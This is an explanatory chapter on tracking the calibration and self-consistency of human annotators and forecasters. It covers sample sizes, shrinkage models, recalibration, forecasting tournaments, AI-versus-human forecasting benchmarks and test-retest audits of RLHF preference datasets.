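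Balanced blocks directly change people's criterion for reporting a target. In search experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short bursts of common targets with feedback made people readier to report rare targets after the feedback stopped. Weatherford and colleagues report that such bursts have not solved the problem of missed rare targets in identity checks. In Wolfe's experiment, an even mix made people's criterion laxer, and the prevalence that would leave it unchanged is unknown.

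A laxer criterion also produces many false alarms when positive items are rare. For the participant in the first table, moving the criterion from 0.5 back to 0 in a set of 1,000 images with 10 melanomas would catch about two more melanomas and add about 120 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a specialist reviews every "yes", but wasteful if the answers go straight into a training set. Balancing also requires the organiser to know roughly which items are positive before anyone labels them, although balancing only the gold questions avoids this problem.

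Recording each person's answer before showing the AI's keeps the AI from influencing that answer, but not answers to later items. Glickman and Sharot's participants became biased in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. An organiser could also have some annotators work without AI suggestions throughout and compare their labels with everyone else's. This would reveal drift that the annotators themselves don't notice, but it would give up some of the time that the suggestions save.

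## Longitudinal studies: tracking a person's calibration over weeks and years

To find out whether a participant has drifted, an organiser needs a record of that person's answers over time and a way to tell real change from luck. Detecting a change in calibration takes more answers than detecting a change in accuracy, because each point on a calibration curve uses only the answers given at one level of confidence.

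### How many answers it takes

When a well-calibrated participant answers n gold questions at 80% confidence, chance moves the share they get right above or below 80%. The typical size of this movement is the standard error:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For a perfectly calibrated person answering at 80% confidence, the standard error of the percentage correct is about 6 percentage points with 40 answers and 4 with 100. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors, so with 40 answers this person could easily get anywhere from 68% to 92% right.

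Detecting a change takes even more answers. The table is for a test that wrongly flags 5% of people who haven't changed and catches 80% of those who have. The middle column is for comparing a person's recent answers with the fixed standard of 80%. The last column is for comparing two periods, such as January and June, which takes more answers because chance affects both.

| Fall in the share correct | Answers needed, against a fixed 80% | Answers needed in each of two periods |
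|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 1,094 |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 294 |
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 82 |

The 137 usable answers must all be to gold questions, which have known answers, and be given at 80% confidence. If a participant gives a fifth of their answers at that confidence and, as in the DiagnosUs contests, one image in three has a known answer, they need to judge about 2,055 images.

An organiser can use far fewer gold questions by comparing a person's average confidence with their overall share of correct answers. Every gold question then contributes to the same estimate, and the standard error after 100 of them is at most 5 percentage points. This comparison misses errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard images and underconfidence on easy ones.

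The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. A forecaster who is 80% sure that a ceasefire will hold may answer ten questions that all depend on it, and get all ten right or all ten wrong. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), people whose beliefs obey the rules of probability should expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgment. Without this feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. The forecaster's ten answers can therefore be reasonable and still look badly calibrated.

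Labelling has the same problem when a participant misunderstands a category and repeats the mistake on every similar image. If answers come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group, then

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

One hundred answers collected in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group, give about as much information as 36 independent answers. For answers given at 80% confidence, this raises the standard error of the person's measured accuracy from 4 percentage points to nearly 7.

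### Telling change from luck

The simplest way to track someone's calibration over time is with a rolling window, such as the share correct among their last 100 answers at 80% confidence. If their true rate suddenly falls from 80% to 70%, the window shows half the fall after 50 more answers and all of it after 100. A shorter window reacts sooner but is noisier.

Rolling windows also make chance variation look like a trend. Each window shares 99 of its 100 answers with the next, so the plotted line moves smoothly even when the participant's calibration isn't changing. Repeated checking adds false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged participant, 20 checks on separate sets of answers have a 64% chance of flagging them at least once.

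A hierarchical model reduces the noise by using information about other people. It treats each person's true rate as one draw from a group of rates, and moves each individual result towards the group average:

estimate = group average + w × (person's result − group average)

w = variance between people / (variance between people + variance due to chance)

For example, suppose that people in a project are right on average on 72% of the answers they give at 80% confidence, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. A new participant gets 24 of 40 right, or 60%. The standard error is about 7.1 points, so w, the weight on the participant's own rate, is 6² / (6² + 7.1²), or 0.42, and the estimate of their true rate is 67%. If the participant still has 60% right after 400 answers, w rises to 0.88 and the estimate falls to 61%. A fuller model can let each person's rate change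 gradually from week to week.

This method makes unusual people look ordinary until they have answered many questions. It also pulls people towards the wrong average if the group mixes, say, pathologists and novices, so the model should give each subgroup its own average.

The same calculation explains regression to the mean. The participant who got 60% right should get about 67% of the next 40 right without having improved, because people with very low scores have usually been unlucky as well as less accurate. An organiser who sent everyone with that score on a calibration course would see an improvement of about 7 points even if the course were useless. A fair test would pick some low scorers at random for the course and compare them with the rest.

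Changes in the items can be just as misleading. Suppose a participant can't tell easy cells from hard ones, so they report 80% confidence on every cell, and they are right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. In the first month, two-thirds of the cells are easy, and the participant is right 80% of the time. In the second month, only one-third are easy, and the participant's accuracy falls to 70%. With enough answers, a test will correctly detect this 10-point fall, even though the participant is judging exactly as before.

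The organiser can avoid this by including gold questions with the same mix of difficulty in every period, or by comparing each person with others who judged the same items. The comparison removes differences in difficulty, but it also hides any change that affects everyone.

### Correcting a person's probabilities

Once a participant has answered enough gold questions, the organiser can fit a recalibration curve to their answers. A common choice is linear in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The correction is

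log-odds of corrected probability = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated probability

The slope corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, so an overconfident person gets a slope below 1. A slope above 1 pushes probabilities outwards, and a slope of 1 leaves confidence unchanged. The intercept corrects a leaning towards "yes" or "no" by moving all the log-odds in the same direction. It is negative for someone who consistently overstates the chance of a blast.

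Suppose a participant's gold questions give a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.3, and they now say that a cell has a 90% chance of being a blast. The log-odds of 90% are ln 9, or 2.20. The corrected log-odds are −0.3 + 0.6 × 2.20, or 1.02, which is a probability of 73%. The same curve changes 50% to 43% and 10% to 17%. (Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the organiser first has to replace them with values such as 1% and 99%.)

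Any standard program for logistic regression can estimate the two numbers, but 40 gold questions are rarely enough for one person. If most of the participant's answers lie between about 18% and 82%, a slope of 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.27 after 40 answers, so the organiser can't rule out that the person needed no correction. After 100 answers, the standard error falls to roughly 0.17. A hierarchical model helps here too, by starting everyone on the group's curve and moving them to their own as answers accumulate. The organiser should then test the curve on later gold questions, since it will look better than it is on the ones used to fit it.

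For preference data, an organiser can track calibration only on a related factual question, such as how likely it is that most other annotators will choose reply A.

### Four years of forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project collected one of the longest records of people's probability judgments. It was a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year the participants could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They could revise a forecast until the question closed.

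*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that ran through all four tournaments. The project randomly assigned participants to training or no training and, with few exceptions, kept those who returned the next year in the same condition. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a comparison class (a set of similar past events), average independent evidence, update on news and watch for common biases. All participants could see their own score and their rank within their condition, and they received gift certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

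The Brier scores below use an older scale, from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Tournament | Forecasters, untrained and trained | Average Brier score, untrained and trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152, 119 | 0.42, 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194, 205 | 0.39, 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116, 97 | 0.34, 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131, 102 | 0.38, 0.35 | 7% |

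In the first year, another 113 people learned to think through scenarios instead, and improved by 11%. The trained groups were ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament, about nine months apart. The short feedback experiments could not have shown a gain this durable. Unlike calibration feedback, the training taught people how to arrive at a probability, and according to Chang and colleagues it improved resolution as well as calibration.

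The analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and those who stay that long may differ from those who leave. It's also unclear which parts of the training worked. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate than others. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and comparison classes may suit easier questions. Forecasts linked to post-mortems were much less accurate, probably because people write post-mortems after mistakes.

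Whether practice appears to help depends on how it is measured. A previous year in the tournament made no significant difference to scores. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In the third, the veterans did worse, averaging 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33.

These comparisons are unfair to the veterans, though. After each year, the project moved the top 2% of each condition into a separate group of "superforecasters", so the best veterans were missing from the comparisons. In the third year, people from rival teams in the same research programme joined the participant pool, so some of the "newcomers" had probably been forecasting for years.

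The number of forecasts a person made per question was a better guide to accuracy. People who revised more often were more accurate in all four years, after accounting for training and cognitive ability. Trained people also revised more, making 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 for untrained people. Chang and colleagues tested whether more frequent revision explained part of the benefit of training. Their detailed results support this explanation in the first and third years but not in the other two.

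They call these repeated forecasts "targeted practice", but revising a forecast can improve a person's score without making them a better forecaster. The tournament carried each forecast forward day by day and averaged the Brier score over all the days. Someone who says 60% in March and changes to 95% in April, after reading that a treaty is about to be signed, scores better for the rest of the question's life than an equally skilled person who never updates their forecast. More diligent people may also revise more and think harder. The experiment assigned training at random but didn't assign anyone to revise, so the evidence that training improves forecasting is much stronger than the evidence that practice does.

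This distinction matters for a labelling project because a blood cell doesn't change while the participant is away. Looking at it again may still help, but there will be no new information about it.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied three years of the project's tournament, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. It found that the forecasters' confidence also roughly matched their accuracy.

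### Chess players who think they are underrated

Tournament chess players receive even better feedback. Chess organisations give each player a public rating and update it as results come in. Most use a version of the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so equally rated players expect to score 0.5.

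Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. The players had competed in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. When asked what rating would reflect their true ability, they gave answers that averaged 89 points above their actual ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player who really was 89 points stronger than their rating would score about 0.625 points per game against opponents with the same rating. About 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

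Some players are underrated because ratings lag behind the ability of anyone who is improving quickly, such as a child who has just started lessons. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. This test is strict, since a player who claimed 89 extra points and gained 60 counts as having failed. Still, if most of these players had been underrated, far more of them should have reached their claimed level.

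Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top players were calibrated. Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, because some low-rated players have recently been unlucky and are right to say they are better than their rating. It can't explain why players as a whole rated themselves too highly, because luck balances out between opponents.

### Why forecasters and chess players differ

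In one study, forecasters estimated how likely an event was, and in the other, chess players rated their own skill. A person can be well calibrated about events and still overrate their own skill. Researchers call excessive certainty about an answer "overprecision" and an inflated view of one's own performance "overestimation".

The feedback also differed. Each forecast received a score that depended directly on the stated probability, so forecasters could see how much overconfidence hurt their scores. Chess players learn how strong they are from their results, but nobody scores their estimates of their own strength, and a player can blame a disappointing rating on a run of bad luck.

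*Unskilled and optimistic*, a study of competitive bridge players, suggests that the missing score isn't the whole explanation, because people can stay optimistic about themselves even when their predictions are checked directly. Players predicted their result before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They knew how they compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept predicting that the next session would go better than it did.

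The samples also differed. About two-thirds of the forecasters in the later years reported some graduate education, and the analysis included only the more active of them. The chess players ranged in age from children to 88-year-olds and in skill from weak players to the very best, who were calibrated.

In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) give another reason not to expect the results to agree. They measured overconfidence in baseball forecasts, pattern puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and followed up ten months later. Overestimation and overplacement (the belief that one ranks higher than one does) were not stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how the researchers measured it.

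An organiser should therefore ask people how confident they are with each answer, instead of asking how good they are at the job. A recalibration curve fitted to someone's judgments of blood cells may not suit their judgments of moles, even if they use the same slider.

### Forecasters as a human baseline for AI

Developers now test AI systems on questions about future events, because a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. A score on such questions is hard to interpret on its own, since some years are easier to predict than others. It can be compared with the scores of panels of forecasters with long track records who answered the same questions.

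Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters faced a team of the ten best AI bots. Metaculus picks its Pros for their past accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for what happened)

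A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −0.26 per question, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). On a typical question, they gave the actual outcome about 99.7% as much probability as the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, their score was −20.03, which corresponds to about 82% as much probability as the Pros gave.

The two teams are statistically tied, but either could have a true lead of around 6 points, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The data also can't show whether the bots have improved since spring 2026, when they scored −1.25 (p = 0.784 for the change), although their gain since 2025 is large.

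Individual rankings look better for the Pros. Four of them beat every individual bot, which is more impressive because some of the 274 bots were bound to be lucky. Six Pros finished in the top ten, down from nine one season earlier.

In the spring season, the Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and discussed them in comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The human score therefore measures how well a group of proven forecasters did together, and is weak evidence of how well one of them would do alone in ten minutes.

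Such a panel is a good stand-in for the people a government or company might hire for an important forecast. A model that matches it has matched strong human work on those questions. The panel doesn't represent the public, or specialists in a subject who have never learned to forecast. It represents excellent forecasters as a whole only imprecisely. The significance test accounts for luck in which questions were chosen but not in which people were, and ten other Pros might have scored several points higher or lower.

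Selection also has a large effect on the bots' score. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing the best ten raised the score by almost 12 points. Anyone who reports that "AI" or "humans" won should say which ones, and how the organiser picked them. The organiser should also select the team on different questions from those in the final comparison, because scores on the selection questions will tend to overstate the chosen team's skill, through regression to the mean. Metaculus used separate questions in spring, when it chose the bot team on questions that the Pros didn't answer.

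A panel's results also go out of date. ForecastBench, another comparison of AI systems with people, uses superforecasters as its human reference. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It estimates how they would have done on newer questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

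Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a new round would only postpone the problem. It argues that AI systems tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, while good forecasters can ignore news that doesn't matter. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It also cites Metaculus Pros as leading "by a large margin", which fits the early 2025 results but not those of spring or summer 2026. Its point about the ageing baseline is stronger. The obvious remedy is to repeat some of the panel's work every season, as Metaculus does, but that is expensive, and some panel members will leave between rounds.

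Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that researchers should find out how far this extends to other kinds. One example is a conditional question, such as how a party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Human baselines will be harder to build for conditional questions. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast, so a panel has to answer many more questions to produce the same number of usable scores.

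## Audits: how often people give the same answer twice

Self-consistency checks use repeated items to estimate effort, but repeats also measure how stable people's answers are. Self-agreement is the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way both times. A high rate doesn't make the answers valid, since an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may agree with themselves perfectly even when the organiser meant something else. A low rate is more informative, because one answer is then a poor guide to what the same person would say another time.

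### Planting repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that an annotator is shown a second time, with no sign that it is a repeat. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and that the two showings be separated by at least 20 other items and, where possible, fall in different sessions. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each costs an extra $250.

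They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the measured agreement rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points for someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time. That is usually enough to identify someone who picks between two replies at random, and so agrees with themselves about half the time, but not to rank careful annotators.

The organiser also has to decide what counts as the same answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, and the new rating was always within one point of the first. This is a lenient test, since two ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time. Different annotators agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha, which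 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The annotators probably had fairly stable standards that differed from person to person.

A high rate of repeated answers can be misleading when one label is rare. An annotator who labels a random 10% of items offensive each time will give the same label twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), almost always because both answers were "not offensive". The organiser should therefore also check how often items given the rare label get it again when shown a second time.

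### How long to wait

Memory inflates self-agreement if the repeat comes too soon. Let m be the share of items on which participants repeat a remembered answer and a the rate at which fresh judgments match:

observed self-agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

If fresh judgments match 68% of the time and the participant remembers a quarter of the items, the organiser will see 76%.

A longer gap between showings weakens memory of the first answer but gives people more time to change their minds. An annotator may learn in the meantime that a confident reply was wrong, in which case their new answer is better but lowers their self-agreement. Two showings can't distinguish such changes from noise, but a third helps. If the answers are only noisy, the first and third will match as often as the first and second, whereas if people are gradually changing their minds, the first and third will match less often.

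The right gap between repeat judgments also depends on the items. People easily forget individual blood cells after seeing hundreds of similar ones, but they may recognise a reply to a question they once asked.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion. Survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes, and explain them by people's wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

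A constructed preference is a real judgment that someone forms when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time. For example, people may choose option A over option B when they compare them directly, but give B the higher number when they rate each one separately. Their answers partly reflect what they care about, but a change in wording or format can reverse them.

Repeated questions can show whether annotators have different preferences or are just guessing. Suppose that 100 annotators split evenly between two replies. If 50 of them reliably prefer each reply, a developer could build a chatbot that adapts to its user. If all 100 are guessing, there is nothing to adapt to. The two situations produce identical data when each person answers once. When people answer the same question again, self-agreement is 100% in the first situation and 50% in the second.

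### An audit of two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two existing collections. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

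Neither dataset contains planned repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used a language model to measure how similar the texts were, and compared the scores each person gave to similar texts. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Typical annotator's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
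| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

They then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and sorted them by the most likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that would explain the difference. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
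- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- Four were measurement artifacts, which come from confusion or careless reading. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's words, and the same person scored this 47 and 1.
- The last was a real but unsettled opinion. A chatbot had agreed with a political statement, and the person scored its reply 63 and 85.

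All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that the classes are meaningful, but they had used content type to help assign the classes, so a strong association was almost inevitable.

### What the pairs can show

These 44 cases illustrate instability but can't show how common it is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having different scores. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical pairs with similar scores. The "Hello" exchange comes from only one person.

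Most of the other PRISM pairs aren't repeats. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the replies differed, so one may have deserved a higher score. The total is also uncertain. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM fits this larger set better. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to produce that figure, but the 44 identical pairs differed by 35.

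Some of the identical pairs may have been rated on the same screen. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model and rated both, even if the text was identical. This would explain why the 44 include prompts that hardly anyone would type in two separate conversations, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." Unequal scores for identical neighbouring replies suggest that people use an unnumbered slider loosely or feel that they ought to rank the replies, but don't show that anyone's opinion changed. The three "Hello" scores must span at least two screens, though, because these later screens held only two replies and the opening replies all came from different models.

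Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that their slider would add some noise within each person's ratings, but they accepted it because a slider also records how strongly someone prefers a reply.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one request about hurting an animal asks for more graphic detail than the other, so a careful person should rate it as more harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues classified the pairs in detail, they counted a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are gaps of this kind.

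Their stricter count is more convincing. It includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction, and it finds 78 cases among the 673 observations, or 11.6%. The three pairs that they considered equivalent show two different problems:

| Subject of both requests | Average harm ratings for the two wordings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
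|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2, 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2, 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6, 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, individual ratings changed a great deal but the averages stayed almost the same, so asking more people would remove most of the noise. For the reactor, one wording scored 15 points higher on average. More raters would only measure this effect of wording more precisely. (People may also have disagreed that the requests were equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output.)

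### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped the requests by theme, such as child safety or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

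Each annotator's ratio compares how much their ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random requests. A ratio of 1 means the two vary equally, and a lower ratio means the person is more consistent within themes. Annotators with ratios below the median rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, so it won't average out like ordinary noise.

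However, this ratio doesn't compare two answers to the same question. A person who rates every request about child safety between 90 and 100 and every request about finance between 5 and 15 will have a ratio close to 0. Another person who looks at the details and spreads their ratings from 10 to 90 within both themes will have a ratio close to 1. Either of them might give exactly the same ratings a month later. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to range from harmless to plainly harmful requests, so wide variation within a theme may be a sign of careful reading. The ratio may also be mathematically linked to severity, because someone who rates nearly everything in a serious theme close to 100 has little room to vary there.

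The published 18.6% is hard to reconstruct. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen out of 150 requests is 11.3%. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them or refer to a smaller set of requests.

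Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts. If 55 of 100 people rate a request as harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will reach the opposite verdict about one time in six. PluriHarms deliberately includes many requests with splits this close, so a fair test would compare the consistent half with random halves.

It is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering by this ratio also removes the more lenient annotators. That may be a reasonable decision about how cautious a chatbot should be, but developers shouldn't treat it as quality control.

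### Inattention and better noise models

The simplest explanation for these inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. The first claim is difficult to assess because they report no separate analysis of attention checks. The second holds up for the reactor requests, since random clicking wouldn't make one wording score 15 points higher. It holds up less well for greetings, because a person who rates the same polite greeting 10 and 100 may have no opinion about greetings or may just as easily have stopped reading, and the scores look the same in both cases.

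Ghafouri and colleagues also address another objection, that statistical models can already handle unreliable annotators, for instance by estimating how noisy or lenient each person is. They argue that the four kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. In their view, an organiser should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and keep opinions that are real but unsettled. They add that standard noise models work poorly when the bias is in one direction.

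The argument about remedies is the better of the two. A model with a separate leniency term for each annotator could account for much of the 13-point difference. But if each person answered only once, no model can be used to distinguish an even split of firm opinions from an even split of guesses. The audit therefore provides a good reason to collect repeated answers, even though its estimates of inconsistency are shaky.

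### Repeats planned in advance

Two studies from 2026 deliberately asked people to repeat judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their previous choices, and chose the same reply 68% of the time. They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called that reply "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

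It makes sense that strong preferences are more stable, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance in so few comparisons. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test their models. This makes the data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier, because close calls are the hardest choices to predict.

Hidden repeats can also show whether an annotator's standard is drifting. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two annotators who marked annoying phrases each saw 80 of their earlier items again under new identifiers. One gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. If the annotators had been growing more irritable, many more labels should have changed to "annoying" than from it. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the second changed two to it and none from it.

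These numbers are too small to rule out modest drift. The repeats also came from the same batch as the originals, so they couldn't show the second annotator's shift between batches labelled on different days. An organiser has to repeat items from an earlier session to test for drift between sessions.

### The noise ceiling

If people don't always repeat their own choices, a model can't predict those choices perfectly. The best score it could reach, called the noise ceiling, can be higher than the rate at which people agree with themselves.

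Self-agreement alone doesn't determine how accurately a model can predict a participant's choices. Suppose a participant has a favourite in every pair of replies but chooses it only 80% of the time. If they see each pair twice, their two choices match when they pick the favourite both times or neither time, so self-agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always names the favourite will be right 80% of the time, because only the participant's answer is noisy. Suppose another participant is certain about 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Self-agreement is again 68% (0.36 + 0.64 × ½), but no model can predict this participant's choices with more than 68% accuracy.

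| Source of the inconsistency | Self-agreement | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Some noise on every pair | 68% | 80% |
| Certainty on 36% of pairs, coin flips on 64% | 68% | 68% |

For choices between two options, the ceiling lies between these extremes if the repeats are independent. An organiser can narrow the range by showing each pair more than twice, which reveals whether the changed answers are concentrated in a few pairs. If participants remember some of their answers, observed self-agreement and any ceiling based on it will be too high.

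In the memory study, the model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and people repeated such preferences 73.9% of the time. Self-agreement of 73.9% is compatible with a ceiling on accuracy anywhere from 74% to 85%, even before allowing for the small number of repeats. The model may therefore still have substantial room to improve, even though the two figures are close.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model has to predict one person's answer or a group's. If nine people share the same favourite and each chooses it 80% of the time, their majority picks it 98% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people want chatbots to place advertisements, measured the stability of group preferences by repeatedly splitting its annotations into random halves. The halves agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. These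 figures show that another sample of similar annotations would give similar averages, which can be true even when individuals often contradict themselves. According to the benchmark's documentation, they are not a ceiling on human performance.

### Scoring models against people's own repeats

Some researchers use language models to simulate particular people, and use those people's own repeat answers as the standard. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spoke with an AI interviewer for two hours, then completed surveys and economic games, and repeated the outcome measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model various kinds of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.

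On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Researchers commonly report the model's accuracy divided by this figure. The table compares that ratio with how much of the gap between a simple baseline and people's self-agreement each method closes. The baseline predicts the sample's most common answer for everyone.

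| Method of prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by self-agreement | Progress from baseline to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

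Dividing by self-agreement gives the baseline a score of 75%, even though the baseline uses no information about any individual. A simulation based on demographics is barely better, at 76%. Interview and survey answers clearly help, by the amounts shown in the last column.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency can also give the model a high score because the questions are poor. A model with 55% accuracy on questions that people answer consistently 60% of the time gets the same 92%. That score may mean only that people's answers to those questions are mostly noise, so an organiser should always report accuracy and consistency separately.

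With correlations, it's easy to compare the wrong numbers. Researchers often correct a correlation for noise on both sides with Spearman's formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's reliability × model's reliability)

On survey questions with ordered answers, people's first and second answers correlated at 0.76. The best simulation's answers correlated with people's at 0.64, or 0.74 after correction for people's inconsistency. A perfect simulation would score about 0.87 (the square root of 0.76) before correction and 1 after it, so 0.64 should be compared with 0.87, and 0.74 with 1. Comparing 0.74 with 0.76 would wrongly suggest that the simulation is nearly as good as a person's own second answer.

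Good results on one kind of question may not extend to others. The two-hour interviews helped the model a lot in predicting people's attitudes, but apparently didn't help it predict how they would divide money. In the economic games, the simulation given interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.27 of the simulation given only demographic details. People's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21.

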